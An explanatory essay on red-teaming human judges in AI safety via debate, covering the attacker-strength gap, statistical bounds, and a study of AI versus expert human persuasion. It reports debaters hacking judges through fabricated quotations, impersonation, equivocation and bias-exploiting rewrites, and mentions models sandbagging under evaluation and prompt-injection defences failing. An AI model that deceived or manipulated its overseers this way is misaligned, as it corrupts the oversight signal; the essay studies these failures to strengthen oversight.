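# The attacker-strength gap in red-teaming debate judges with present-day persuaders

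## How debate relies on a human judge, and why judges are tested with today's attackers

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions that people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. The judge's decisions are the only feedback about truth that the systems get from this training. Researchers have therefore begun testing judges by having people or current AI models try to persuade them of false answers. But debate is meant for supervising systems that would argue better than these testers, and it is an open question how much the tests reveal about how judges would do against such systems.

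The proposal addresses a weakness in how developers now train chat models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This works only as long as people can tell good output from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by how well people can judge them. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. Others they cannot do but can grade, such as a simulated robot's backflip. On harder tasks, an answer's flaws may be too subtle for the grader to notice, so another system has to point them out. That system may also be wrong, so something has to check its criticism, and so on. The paper proposes ending this regress with a debate, in which each side points out flaws in the other's case until the judge has seen enough to decide. The wider problem of supervising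 systems on tasks beyond the supervisor's own ability is called scalable oversight.

### The game and its hypothesis

Debate is a zero-sum game in which two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge then reads the whole exchange and names the winner. Irving and colleagues suggest the judge could choose whoever "said the most useful true thing".

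One example debate is about where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska, the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so it would win if the debate stopped there. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the Alaska debater has no reply, the judge decides for Bali.

The learning algorithm then uses the verdict as its training signal. It makes the Bali debater more likely to repeat the kind of play that won and the Alaska debater less likely to repeat the kind that lost, and it does this over a great many questions. The two debaters can be copies of one model, which then improves by playing against itself. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggest training another model to predict the judge's verdicts and letting it decide most of the debates. After training,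 the developer can ask a question and take the system's opening answer without staging a debate.

Irving and colleagues argue that debate should produce true answers because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) restated this as the hypothesis that optimal play, in which both debaters give the argument most convincing to a human, results in true and useful answers. The hypothesis combines a claim about machine learning, that training can get close to the most convincing play, with a claim about people, that the case a judge finds most convincing after hearing the best reply to it is the true one. Experiments on judges provide evidence only about the second claim. Irving and Askell suspected that it might hold for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it.

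A little mathematics makes the judge's place in the argument exact. Irving and colleagues replace the person with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. It outputs 1 if it sides with the first debater, Alice, and 0 if it sides with the second, Bob. Suppose that each of them makes one statement about the question $q$, Alice $x$ and Bob $y$. Alice can force a win exactly when

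$$\exists x\ \forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, when she has a statement available after which the judge sides with her whatever Bob replies. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all" to the front of the formula. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the question, optimal play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. A judge of the same power who only checks a single system's answers reaches just NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

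So in theory, a weak judge can supervise far stronger debaters. But the theorem lets the theorist choose an algorithm $H$ to suit each problem, and nobody can choose a human judge that way. Irving and colleagues call the complexity argument only an analogy, and they treat whether people are good enough judges as an empirical question.

### Why the best liar is the one that counts

A verdict for Bali is informative only if the Alaska debater was strong. If a strong debater's best objection failed, the judge can infer that the objections that debater didn't raise would have failed too. If the debater was weak, the judge learns only that one objection failed. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a Go amateur who can only count the score. The amateur can guess from one game which of two professionals is better, even without being able to evaluate a single move.

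The "for all $y$" in the formula covers every reply, including lies that nobody has thought of yet. A false answer needs only one line of argument that the judge accepts and the opponent cannot rebut, and training searches for such lines. Training is intended to end at an equilibrium, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes as the state in which neither debater can improve its expected reward by adopting a different policy. If some dishonest policy won more often with this judge than honesty does, honesty would not be an equilibrium, and enough training would probably move the debaters away from it. The judge therefore has to withstand the best dishonest debater that training could produce, whether or not anyone has built it.

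*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest side wins with a modest amount of computation, even if the dishonest side can compute for exponentially many steps. For a problem that takes time $T$ to solve directly, the honest strategy needs time on the order of $T \log T$, and the protocol consults human judgement only a constant number of times. The proof allows for noisy human answers but not for systematically wrong ones. In conference slides on the same work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed this problem as future work, noting that debaters might seek out the questions that human judges systematically get wrong. The proof therefore covers an attacker with far more computing power than the honest side, but not one who is good at finding people's weak spots.

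In the podcast interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Filan asked Irving whether it was dangerous for debaters to have very good models of the person judging them. Irving replied that he would not feel safe if a strong malicious debater were harmless only because it modelled the human badly. He wanted safety to come from a game whose equilibrium is honest behaviour.

Such a debater could exploit systematic errors, which are mistakes that judges make predictably in the same direction, so that more data does not average them out. Random errors, as Buhl and colleagues point out, should average out over the course of training. An early experiment by Irving and colleagues illustrates the difference, with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier had to name a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, one arguing for the right digit and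 one for a wrong one, and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Each picked its moves by search, with ten thousand simulated continuations per move and full access to the judge. The classifier was right on 59.4% of images when the pixels were random and on 88.9% when debaters chose them and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. With random pixels, the mistakes were scattered over the digits. In the debates, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, because the search found that it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

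The weaknesses of human judges are harder to map. Judges who rarely err on ordinary questions may still err often in debates, for a reason given in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. Even if judges are wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally face, trained debaters could repeatedly steer the debate into that 1%.

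### People in the debaters' seats

When Irving and Askell wrote, no AI system could hold this kind of debate in natural language, so they proposed a social-science experiment with no machine learning, in which two people debate and a third judges. The experimenters assign one debater the correct answer (the honest debater) and the other an incorrect one (the dishonest debater). Because the experimenters know the correct answer, they can measure the judge error rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks the wrong side.

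Irving and Askell wanted to know whether, for a given task and judge, the winning strategy is honest. Randomly chosen debaters might do better with honesty only because none of them had learned to lie well. Irving and Askell thought practice and selection help with this but leave open whether a better strategy exists. They also worried that people may be worse at lying than at telling the truth, through inclination or lack of practice, in which case an honest victory would mislead the experimenter.

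Their own trials gave some support for this. In one game, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and each may reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won in informal play. But a judge could ruin the game by asking both players to name as many details of the picture as possible in fifteen seconds, since a human liar struggles to invent details that fast, though an AI system might not. In another trial, an expert debate on a question in theoretical computer science, even the layperson in the room thought the liar was the honest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed.

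Later human experiments kept the design and the limitation. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) described their human debaters as strong but "not optimal", noting that they sometimes misread the story they were arguing about.

In its *Cognitive Science* research agenda, UK AISI still recommends human stand-ins for a narrower purpose, which is to test oversight protocols empirically where language models are not yet capable enough to carry them out. One candidate is prover-estimator debate, a newer version in which one side breaks a claim into subclaims and the other assigns them probabilities. The agenda lists it as never having been tested empirically. UK AISI also cites earlier OpenAI studies in which dishonest human debaters exposed weaknesses that the theory had not covered, winning through ambiguous language or through arguments whose flaw was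 too hard to find.

### Models as attackers

Models can now act as the debaters in ordinary debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical topics in front of human judges. Their experiments with humans involved 507 people in total. Judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, so they improved but were still wrong more than four times in ten.

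They compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues to the judge with no opponent. The adviser defends the true answer in some sessions and the false one in others, and the judge may ask questions. Judges' accuracy did not improve after consultancy (51.25% before, 48.75% after). Because the judge hears only one side, consultancy is the natural baseline for testing whether the opponent in a debate helps. The adviser is a persuader, someone who tries to change a person's view without an opponent. An attacker is any persuader or debater, human or model, who tries to make the judge accept a false answer.

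The debaters that Carro and colleagues used fell some way short of the best liars that even that model could have produced. They had not been trained on judges' verdicts and did not know what the judge believed beforehand. The researchers also had to require each debater to keep to one line of argument, because models tuned to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position, much as people can be reluctant to lie.

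Red-teaming a judge means deliberately trying to make it fail in order to find its weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did this with human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They took detective stories with known culprits, had a model write debates about who did it, and rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known human bias, for instance by padding them or filling them with jargon or fallacies. Each of 369 participants judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The pooled effect is solid enough, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any single technique.

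This attack was also only lightly optimized. The model followed a written rubric, and Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate if it shifted at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. They did not use human verdicts to improve the attack. By contrast, in the automated red-teaming of language models that Irving described to Filan, an attacking model writes about a million questions, a detector flags the answers that look like failures, and further training makes the attacker better at causing them. Human judges are too slow and expensive for that, and a few hundred people judging one debate each give an attacker very little to learn from.

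A debater can be trained against a judge that is itself a model, and the attacks it learns are cruder and more brazen than any a rubric would describe. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible answers to under fifty words. A debater that argued alone learned to use impersonation and remarks such as "The judge is convinced". When a critic joined the debate, it routinely made up quotations or falsely accused its opponent of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. People may well see through such blunt tricks, so a debater trained on human verdicts would presumably learn different ones.

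The tested attacker is the person or model that tried to mislead the judge in an experiment, and the anticipated attacker is the stronger one that an argument for the safety of debate has to cover. The attacker-strength gap is the difference in strength between them.

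## What a red-team result shows about a judge

If a red team spends a month trying to make a judge accept false answers and succeeds in 8% of its debates, that 8% is the judge's error rate against that one team. A safety argument needs the judge's error rate against the strongest debater that training might produce.

### The worst case over a set of attackers

Keep the judge, the questions, the rules and the honest debater the same throughout, and vary only the attacker. Write $e(a)$ for the judge error rate when attacker $a$ argues for the wrong answer. The judge's worst-case error over a set of attackers $S$ is the highest error rate that any attacker in the set can cause:

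$$W(S)=\max_{a\in S} e(a).$$

Suppose three law students cause error rates of 5%, 8% and 12%. The worst-case error over the three is 12%. Adding a fourth student who causes 6% leaves it at 12%, and adding one who causes 30% raises it to 30%. Adding a student can't lower it, because the student who caused 12% is still in the set. In general, if every attacker in $S$ also belongs to $T$, then $W(S)\le W(T)$.

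A red team $R$ is part of a much larger set $A$ of all the attackers that the safety argument has to cover. So $W(R)\le W(A)$, and a red team measures a lower bound on the judge's vulnerability. Running more debates with the same team estimates $W(R)$ more precisely but does not narrow the gap between $W(R)$ and $W(A)$.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) made the same point about image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. In ordinary testing, the average error on a random sample is a fair estimate of the true average, and more data improves it. A risk estimate made with one adversary is "biased downwards", because the true risk is a maximum over all the inputs an adversary could choose, and any one adversary finds only some of the bad ones. They call the shortfall the model's obscurity to that adversary. They recommend asking whether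 the test would have found a weakness if the model had one, which is also a good question about a test of human judges.

The inequality concerns true error rates, but measured rates are also affected by chance. If a team tries twenty attackers and reports the most successful, that attacker's measured success rate is probably higher than its true rate. It is safer to use the lower end of the confidence interval. For the rewritten detective debates of Liu and colleagues, that is a shift of about 3 percentage points towards the manipulated side, rather than the measured 8.6.

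The definition also keeps the honest debater fixed, whereas in self-play the honest debater improves along with the attacker. Judges might err less often with two stronger debaters than with two weaker ones, but red-team results don't imply this, so it needs a separate argument.

### Successful and failed attacks

A successful attack proves that this judge, under these rules, will accept a false answer if someone argues for it in a certain way. Stronger attackers can argue that way too, if "stronger" means able to do everything a weaker attacker can and more. A failed attack shows only that these attackers found no winning argument, either because none exists or because finding one takes a stronger attacker.

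Barnes, Christiano and colleagues built this asymmetry into their research plan in *Writeup*, a report on debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019. Their debaters argued in writing over tricky physics problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes per debate. A single question with a dishonest strategy that reliably won would count as a negative result. For a positive result, the debate format would have to withstand the hardest questions and most devious strategies the team could come up with, including outside red-teaming and cash bounties. They wrote in a footnote that even then they might well be unsure whether the result would carry over to superhuman debaters.

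The dishonest debaters in Barnes and colleagues' experiments found a tactic that often worked. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice with its air, depending on which step the honest debater had challenged. With a few hundred characters per turn, the honest debater often couldn't expose the switch. No test with a superhuman debater was needed to show that this format was unsafe, since a superhuman debater could equivocate in the same way. But the finding applied only to that format. Barnes and colleagues then changed the rules so that debaters could question separate copies of their opponent, and it was again an open question whether the rules would hold up.

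The strategy's reliability matters because human judges make scattered mistakes, so one wrong verdict proves little. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works this out for tests that send a model harmful requests. Suppose a test of 520 requests is meant to tell whether the model fails on 1% of requests or on 0.5%. A single failure favours the lower rate, because the higher one predicts about five. No failures would favour the lower rate even more strongly. The asymmetry therefore holds between an attack that works again on fresh judges and one that doesn't, and a single wrong verdict doesn't show that an attack is of the first kind.

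A red team can also miss weaknesses that its members are able to find. *AutoPI* (2026) covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in the material a model reads in order to take control of the model. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general-purpose attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts allowed. It withstood the same attacker in only 36% when that attacker was limited to a single class of technique. The general-purpose attacker could have used that class too, but evidently didn't use it enough. So if $W(R)$ stands for the most that a team's members could do, even $W(R)$ is higher than what the team reports.

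Research on image classifiers has a long record of defences that passed their original tests and failed later ones. Uesato and colleagues retested five defences in 2018. Two had kept 75% accuracy under attack in their original evaluations, but under stronger tests one fell below 10% and the other to zero. Two more, which had started lower, also ended at or near zero, and the fifth showed no such collapse. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues judged that few defences had withstood attacks designed with them in mind and that other researchers had quickly shown most of them to be incorrect.

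Something similar has since happened with language models. *AutoPI* describes SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection that its developers trained on two simple kinds of attack and reported as robust to stronger, unseen ones. Adaptive attacks later broke its successor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, since red teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs. Human judges may hold out for longer than software does, but the attacks on them so far have been far less thorough.

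### Three hundred debates without a mistake

Suppose a red team runs 300 debates and the judges pick the true answer every time. If the error rate is $p$ and the debates are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is 0.99%. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one mistake with probability above 95%. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of trials.

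*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to statistical papers of 1934 and 1983, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes a medical literature that recommends them for reporting complications that have not yet occurred. They require more trials as the rate falls. By Kaur's figures, the 5% standard takes 299 trials at a rate of 1%, 2,995 at 0.1% and almost 30,000 at 0.01%. Paying judges for even that many trials is not impossible. Liu and colleagues paid a base fee of $4.50 for about fifteen minutes, and at that price 30,000 verdicts would cost about $135,000.

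Good attackers are harder to find. Suppose that 20 people produced the 300 debates, each attacking fifteen times. If their debates were independent, the 1% figure still describes an average over these 20 people. But a safety argument may need to know what share of such people could break the judge, and the sample size for that question is 20. If a share $s$ of the population could do it, the chance that 20 people drawn at random include none of them is $(1-s)^{20}$, which falls to 5% when $s$ is 13.9%. The clean record is therefore consistent with up to about one in seven such attackers being able to break the judge. Even this assumes that anyone able to do it would succeed within fifteen debates, but someone who wins one debate in ten has about a one in five chance of losing fifteen in a row.

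The two figures are the ends of one scale. Trials that come in groups tend to resemble each other, and the standard correction, which Kaur applies to groups of similar prompts, divides the number of trials by

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the size of each group and $\rho$ the correlation within it. Here $m$ is 15. If an attacker's debates have nothing in common ($\rho=0$), there are 300 effective trials. With a modest correlation of 0.1 there are 125, and the bound on the error rate rises to roughly 2.4%. If each attacker either always wins or always loses ($\rho=1$), there are 20 effective trials and the bound is 14%. Kaur warns that the middle of this scale is only an approximation.

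If an attacker learns from each debate and adjusts the next one, Kaur counts all of its debates as a single trial. The most useful red team, made up of the most persistent and inventive attackers, will therefore have few independent trials to report.

A bound of 14%, or even 1%, on the share of dangerous attackers is also not very comforting, because training searches for whatever wins rather than picking a debater at random from a population. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the related argument that when AI systems do research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

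Neither figure applies to attackers from another population. If the only argument that fools the judge takes more skill than any person has, twenty thousand human attackers would produce the same clean record as twenty, and a sufficiently skilled model could still win every debate. Kaur shows that a clean record in one population puts no upper limit on the failure rate in another without an assumption linking the two. The same holds for questions, since debaters may lead a judge to questions that the testers never asked.

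Clean records are unusual because human judges in debate experiments get many verdicts wrong even when nobody uses a special trick. Researchers therefore usually ask whether an attack raised the error rate, which takes more data. Kaur calculates that telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate with 80% reliability takes nearly 3,700 trials on each side of the comparison. Liu and colleagues tested four manipulations, including anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to hold on to whatever they hear first. Anchoring moved verdicts by an estimated 9.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 20.4. The result is not statistically significant, but it doesn't show that judges resist anchoring, because the data also fit a shift of 20 points.

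### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

The attacker-strength gap is the difference in strength between the attacker used in the test and the attacker the judge is expected to face. Debate experiments also involve gaps between the attacker and the judge and between the attacker and the opposing debater. Any one of these gaps can be wide while the others are narrow, as three of the experiments with human judges illustrate.

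| Study | Tested attacker | Attacker's edge over the judge | Attacker's edge over the opposing debater |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Mostly university debaters | Has read the story, while the judge sees only short quotes | None by design, as both come from the same group |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, with no training on verdicts | Knows more about an obscure topic | None by design, as both are copies of one model |
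| Liu and colleagues | A model following a written rubric | Has the full story, while the judge reads only the debate | The opponent's speeches stay the same and cannot answer the manipulation |

Supervision is hard because of the gap between attacker and judge, and experimenters can widen that gap without finding a better attacker. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge could not read the story, and the debaters together could reveal at most about 2% of it per round. Judges still reached 84% accuracy in debate, compared with 74% in consultancy. This is good evidence that debate helps people who lack information. But the attackers were students with a few years' practice, and withholding the story from the judge gave them no new ways to persuade.

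A wrong verdict is weaker evidence of a bad judge when the attacker is much stronger than the opposing debater. In the same study, 46% of the mistaken verdicts in human debates came after the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. A better honest debater might have prevented these mistakes without any change to the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) states that debates between more capable models should lead to more accurate verdicts as long as the models' skill at refuting arguments grows along with their skill at making them.

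Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's speeches, so the opponent was answering a speech that the judge never saw. This probably made the attack look stronger than it would be in a live debate. Only 30% of judges correctly identified the manipulating side, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. An opponent who could point out the trick might have raised that 30% and undone part of the 8.6-point shift. However, the rules forbade both sides to invent facts, which a debater trained only to win might do anyway, so the attack was probably weaker than a trained attacker's would be.

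### Weak attackers and badly prepared ones

When an attack fails, the attacker may have been strong but poorly motivated, prompted or prepared. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports an early example, in which judges did no better in debate than in consultancy when GPT-4 played the debaters. Michael and colleagues offered two explanations: GPT-4 might not yet have matched people at deceiving and arguing, or they might not have worked hard enough on its prompt. If the prompt was the problem, they could have run a better test right away, without waiting for a better model.

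Naming the attacking model does not fully describe a red-team test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and access to tools among the things that can significantly change the result. Keeping only the highest-scoring of several attempts can also change it. The research post *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* used this method with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters and weaker models as judges. Choosing the best of ten attempts was in some cases enough to produce judge hacking, where a debater learns to win the judge's approval without being right.

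*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also trained a model without an opponent, on mathematical questions with known answers. The model judge's approval rose throughout training, but true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Anyone who tested the judge near the peak would have concluded that its verdicts were a sound training signal. The judge did not change after that, but further training turned the model into an attacker that could mislead it.

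A model may also hold back deliberately. Kaur notes that models can underperform when they recognise that they are being evaluated. If an attacker does this, its failure is weaker evidence that the judge is robust than it seems.

Experimenters can check a red team's preparation with a positive control, which is a trial on a target known to have the weakness. Suppose a team breaks weak judges nine times in ten and sound judges one time in ten. If it fails against a new judge, the odds that this judge is weak fall ninefold. If the team also beats sound judges 85% of the time, perhaps because it counts any wrong verdict as a win, the same failure lowers the odds by only a third. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. For a debate experiment, the control could be a group of judges deliberately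 denied some information they need. If a team can't mislead those judges, it is badly prepared or badly motivated, and its failure against better-informed judges is very little evidence that they are sound. Success against the control group shows that the team can exploit that particular weakness, though it may still be unable to exploit others that a stronger attacker would find.

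## How strong present-day human and AI persuaders are

A red team that wants strong attackers can hire unusually persuasive people or use current AI models. Earlier studies often compared models with online survey workers, who are not an obvious choice for a red team. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares models with human experts. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, that covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four, publicly fixing the design and main analyses before collecting data.

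### Four classes of human persuader

The first three experiments measured political attitudes. Each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted six exchanges over 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is the difference in final agreement between the participants it talked to and the control group, in percentage points (pp), adjusted for the issue and initial agreement. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person.

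The AI persuaders were six commercial models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were prompted to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in an earlier study. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes that study, which tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give the human persuaders a fair chance. To find talented amateurs, they held a four-round knockout tournament in which 1,154 online workers competed to persuade strangers, and invited roughly the best tenth into the main experiment. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues by voting for the stances they expected to argue best. The canvassers came from a British fundraising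 firm, and their median career experience was about 10,000 conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and bonuses | Preparation | Effect against control | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
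| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, same prizes, about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

AI beat every class of human persuader, with an effect of about 13 percentage points. Its smallest advantage was over the elite debaters (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1 percentage points).

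Hackenburg and colleagues also give that advantage as 6.0 pp. Both figures use the same debaters, who argued in the first experiment, but different AI conversations. The 4.6 pp figure compares the debaters with AI's average over the first three experiments, which puts all four human classes on one scale. The 6.0 pp figure (interval 4.6 to 7.4) compares them only with AI in the first experiment, where participants were randomly assigned to a debater or a model, so it better estimates how far the debaters fell short of the models they were competing with. AI scored lower in the two later experiments, which lowers the pooled figure.

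A few exceptional human persuaders would matter to a red team even if the average debater lost to AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest was 9.9 pp, against 13.9 pp for AI in the same experiments. Scores from a few conversations are noisy, so their method pulls each person's estimate towards the average for the class, which could understate an exceptional persuader. Without this adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, whereas chance would have produced about 16 if everybody had been exactly as good as the models. These data show little sign of an exceptional human persuader, but they don't cover every kind of talent, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

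### Coaching the debaters and slowing the models

In the second experiment, 43 of the elite debaters returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also review their own earlier conversations, see how much each had persuaded the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

After coaching, the debaters' messages were 19% longer and contained more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 pp, which could easily be chance (interval −0.5 to 2.5). The coached debaters were still the most persuasive people in the study, at 9.7 pp. AI's advantage over them fell from 6.0 pp to 4.1 pp (interval 2.5 to 5.7), but roughly half of that drop comes from AI's lower score in the second experiment, since the debaters gained only about 1 pp.

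Restricting the models made a bigger difference. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore ran a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for about 51 words. Models follow length instructions only loosely, so the researchers set a new target every day:

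$$\ell_t=\frac{\bar E-p_t\,\bar M_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here $\bar E$ is the debaters' average message length, $\bar M_t$ is the model's average up to day $t$, and $p_t$ is the share of planned conversations already collected. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first half of the conversations and the debaters' average was 51, the target for the second half would be $(51-30)/0.5=42$ words. The realized average was 55.

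With these limits, AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 pp, interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the restricted models did 4.2 pp worse than the unrestricted ones. Participants took just as many turns with the restricted models, so shorter conversations do not explain the drop. Because the researchers limited speed and length together, it isn't clear which mattered more. Readers who receive 294 words at once may have less chance to think of objections than readers who wait a minute and a half for 55.

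### The volume of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's advantage to the amount of information it can put into a conversation. They used an automated system to pick out checkable factual claims in the persuaders' messages and look them up on the web. Unrestricted models made about 37 such claims per conversation and restricted ones about 12. Across the 13 groups of persuaders in the first two experiments, counting different models separately, the average number of claims on a logarithmic scale accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. In a statistical model that included both the number of claims and the number of words, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasion between people and unrestricted models.

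The participants' own ratings are consistent with this. Slowing and shortening the AI's replies lowered its scores for strength of argument and for how much people felt they had learned by almost 12 points out of 100. Scores for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by about half as much, and the AI seemed more human. Human persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, the listener's values or open questions in 71% of their conversations, and these were no more persuasive than the fact-heavy ones.

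This evidence is weaker than the result with the restricted models, because the researchers never assigned anyone a number of claims to make. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, so they must have ended up with four or five. The restricted models made about 12 and were no more persuasive, which fits the theory badly. The number of claims probably explains much of AI's advantage over people, but the debaters seem to have got more persuasion from each claim.

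Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with attitude change. Counting only accurate claims predicted 75% of the variation in persuaders' effects, while counting all claims predicted 89%. Participants did not seem to notice the inaccuracies, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

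For debate, this is probably the most worrying finding in the study. A dishonest debater has to make at least some false claims, and a judge who can't look things up seems to give false claims as much weight as true ones. But these conversations had no opponent to expose them.

### Donations, and attitudes months later

Participants lose nothing by changing a rating on a scale, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI was prompted to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The sums are small, but the result makes it harder to attribute the attitude changes to participants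 telling researchers what they seemed to want to hear.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated their attitudes. Among them, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 pp. In the donation experiment, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Unlike the main experiments, this follow-up was not preregistered.

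Fading would matter a lot in an election campaign, but it does little to protect a debate judge. The judge gives a verdict right after reading the debate, when the effect is strongest, and training uses that verdict even if the judge's view later changes. Delaying the verdict by a few months probably wouldn't help much either. People in the study drifted back towards their original views, so a judge who started out wrong would presumably drift back to the wrong answer.

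### Choosing attackers for a red team

In text conversation without tight limits on length and speed, AI models are now more persuasive than human experts. Champion debaters with weeks of notice and cash prizes achieved about two-thirds of the models' effect. A red team made up only of people will therefore tend to underestimate how easily someone with an ordinary commercial model could mislead the judge.

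The rules of the debate matter, though. Barnes and colleagues limit each turn to a few hundred characters, about the length of the elite debaters' messages. If debaters also have time to think, people may be as persuasive as models under such rules, and a red team would do well to include both, since they may find different arguments. People could also do better than they did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, which disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text and prevented human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. Someone who can prepare a speech in advance, or write it with a model's help, should be able to include far more facts. The study did not test people and models working together, which may be the strongest attacker a red team could use today.

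The AI persuaders could also have been stronger. The 13 pp effect is an average over six models, and Claude Opus 4.6 consistently did better than the others. All six used one general strategy that the researchers chose beforehand, and nobody trained them on the results of the conversations. The UK AI Security Institute withholds most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect to train more persuasive models. Training debaters against human judges would produce this kind of data, since every debate ends in a verdict.

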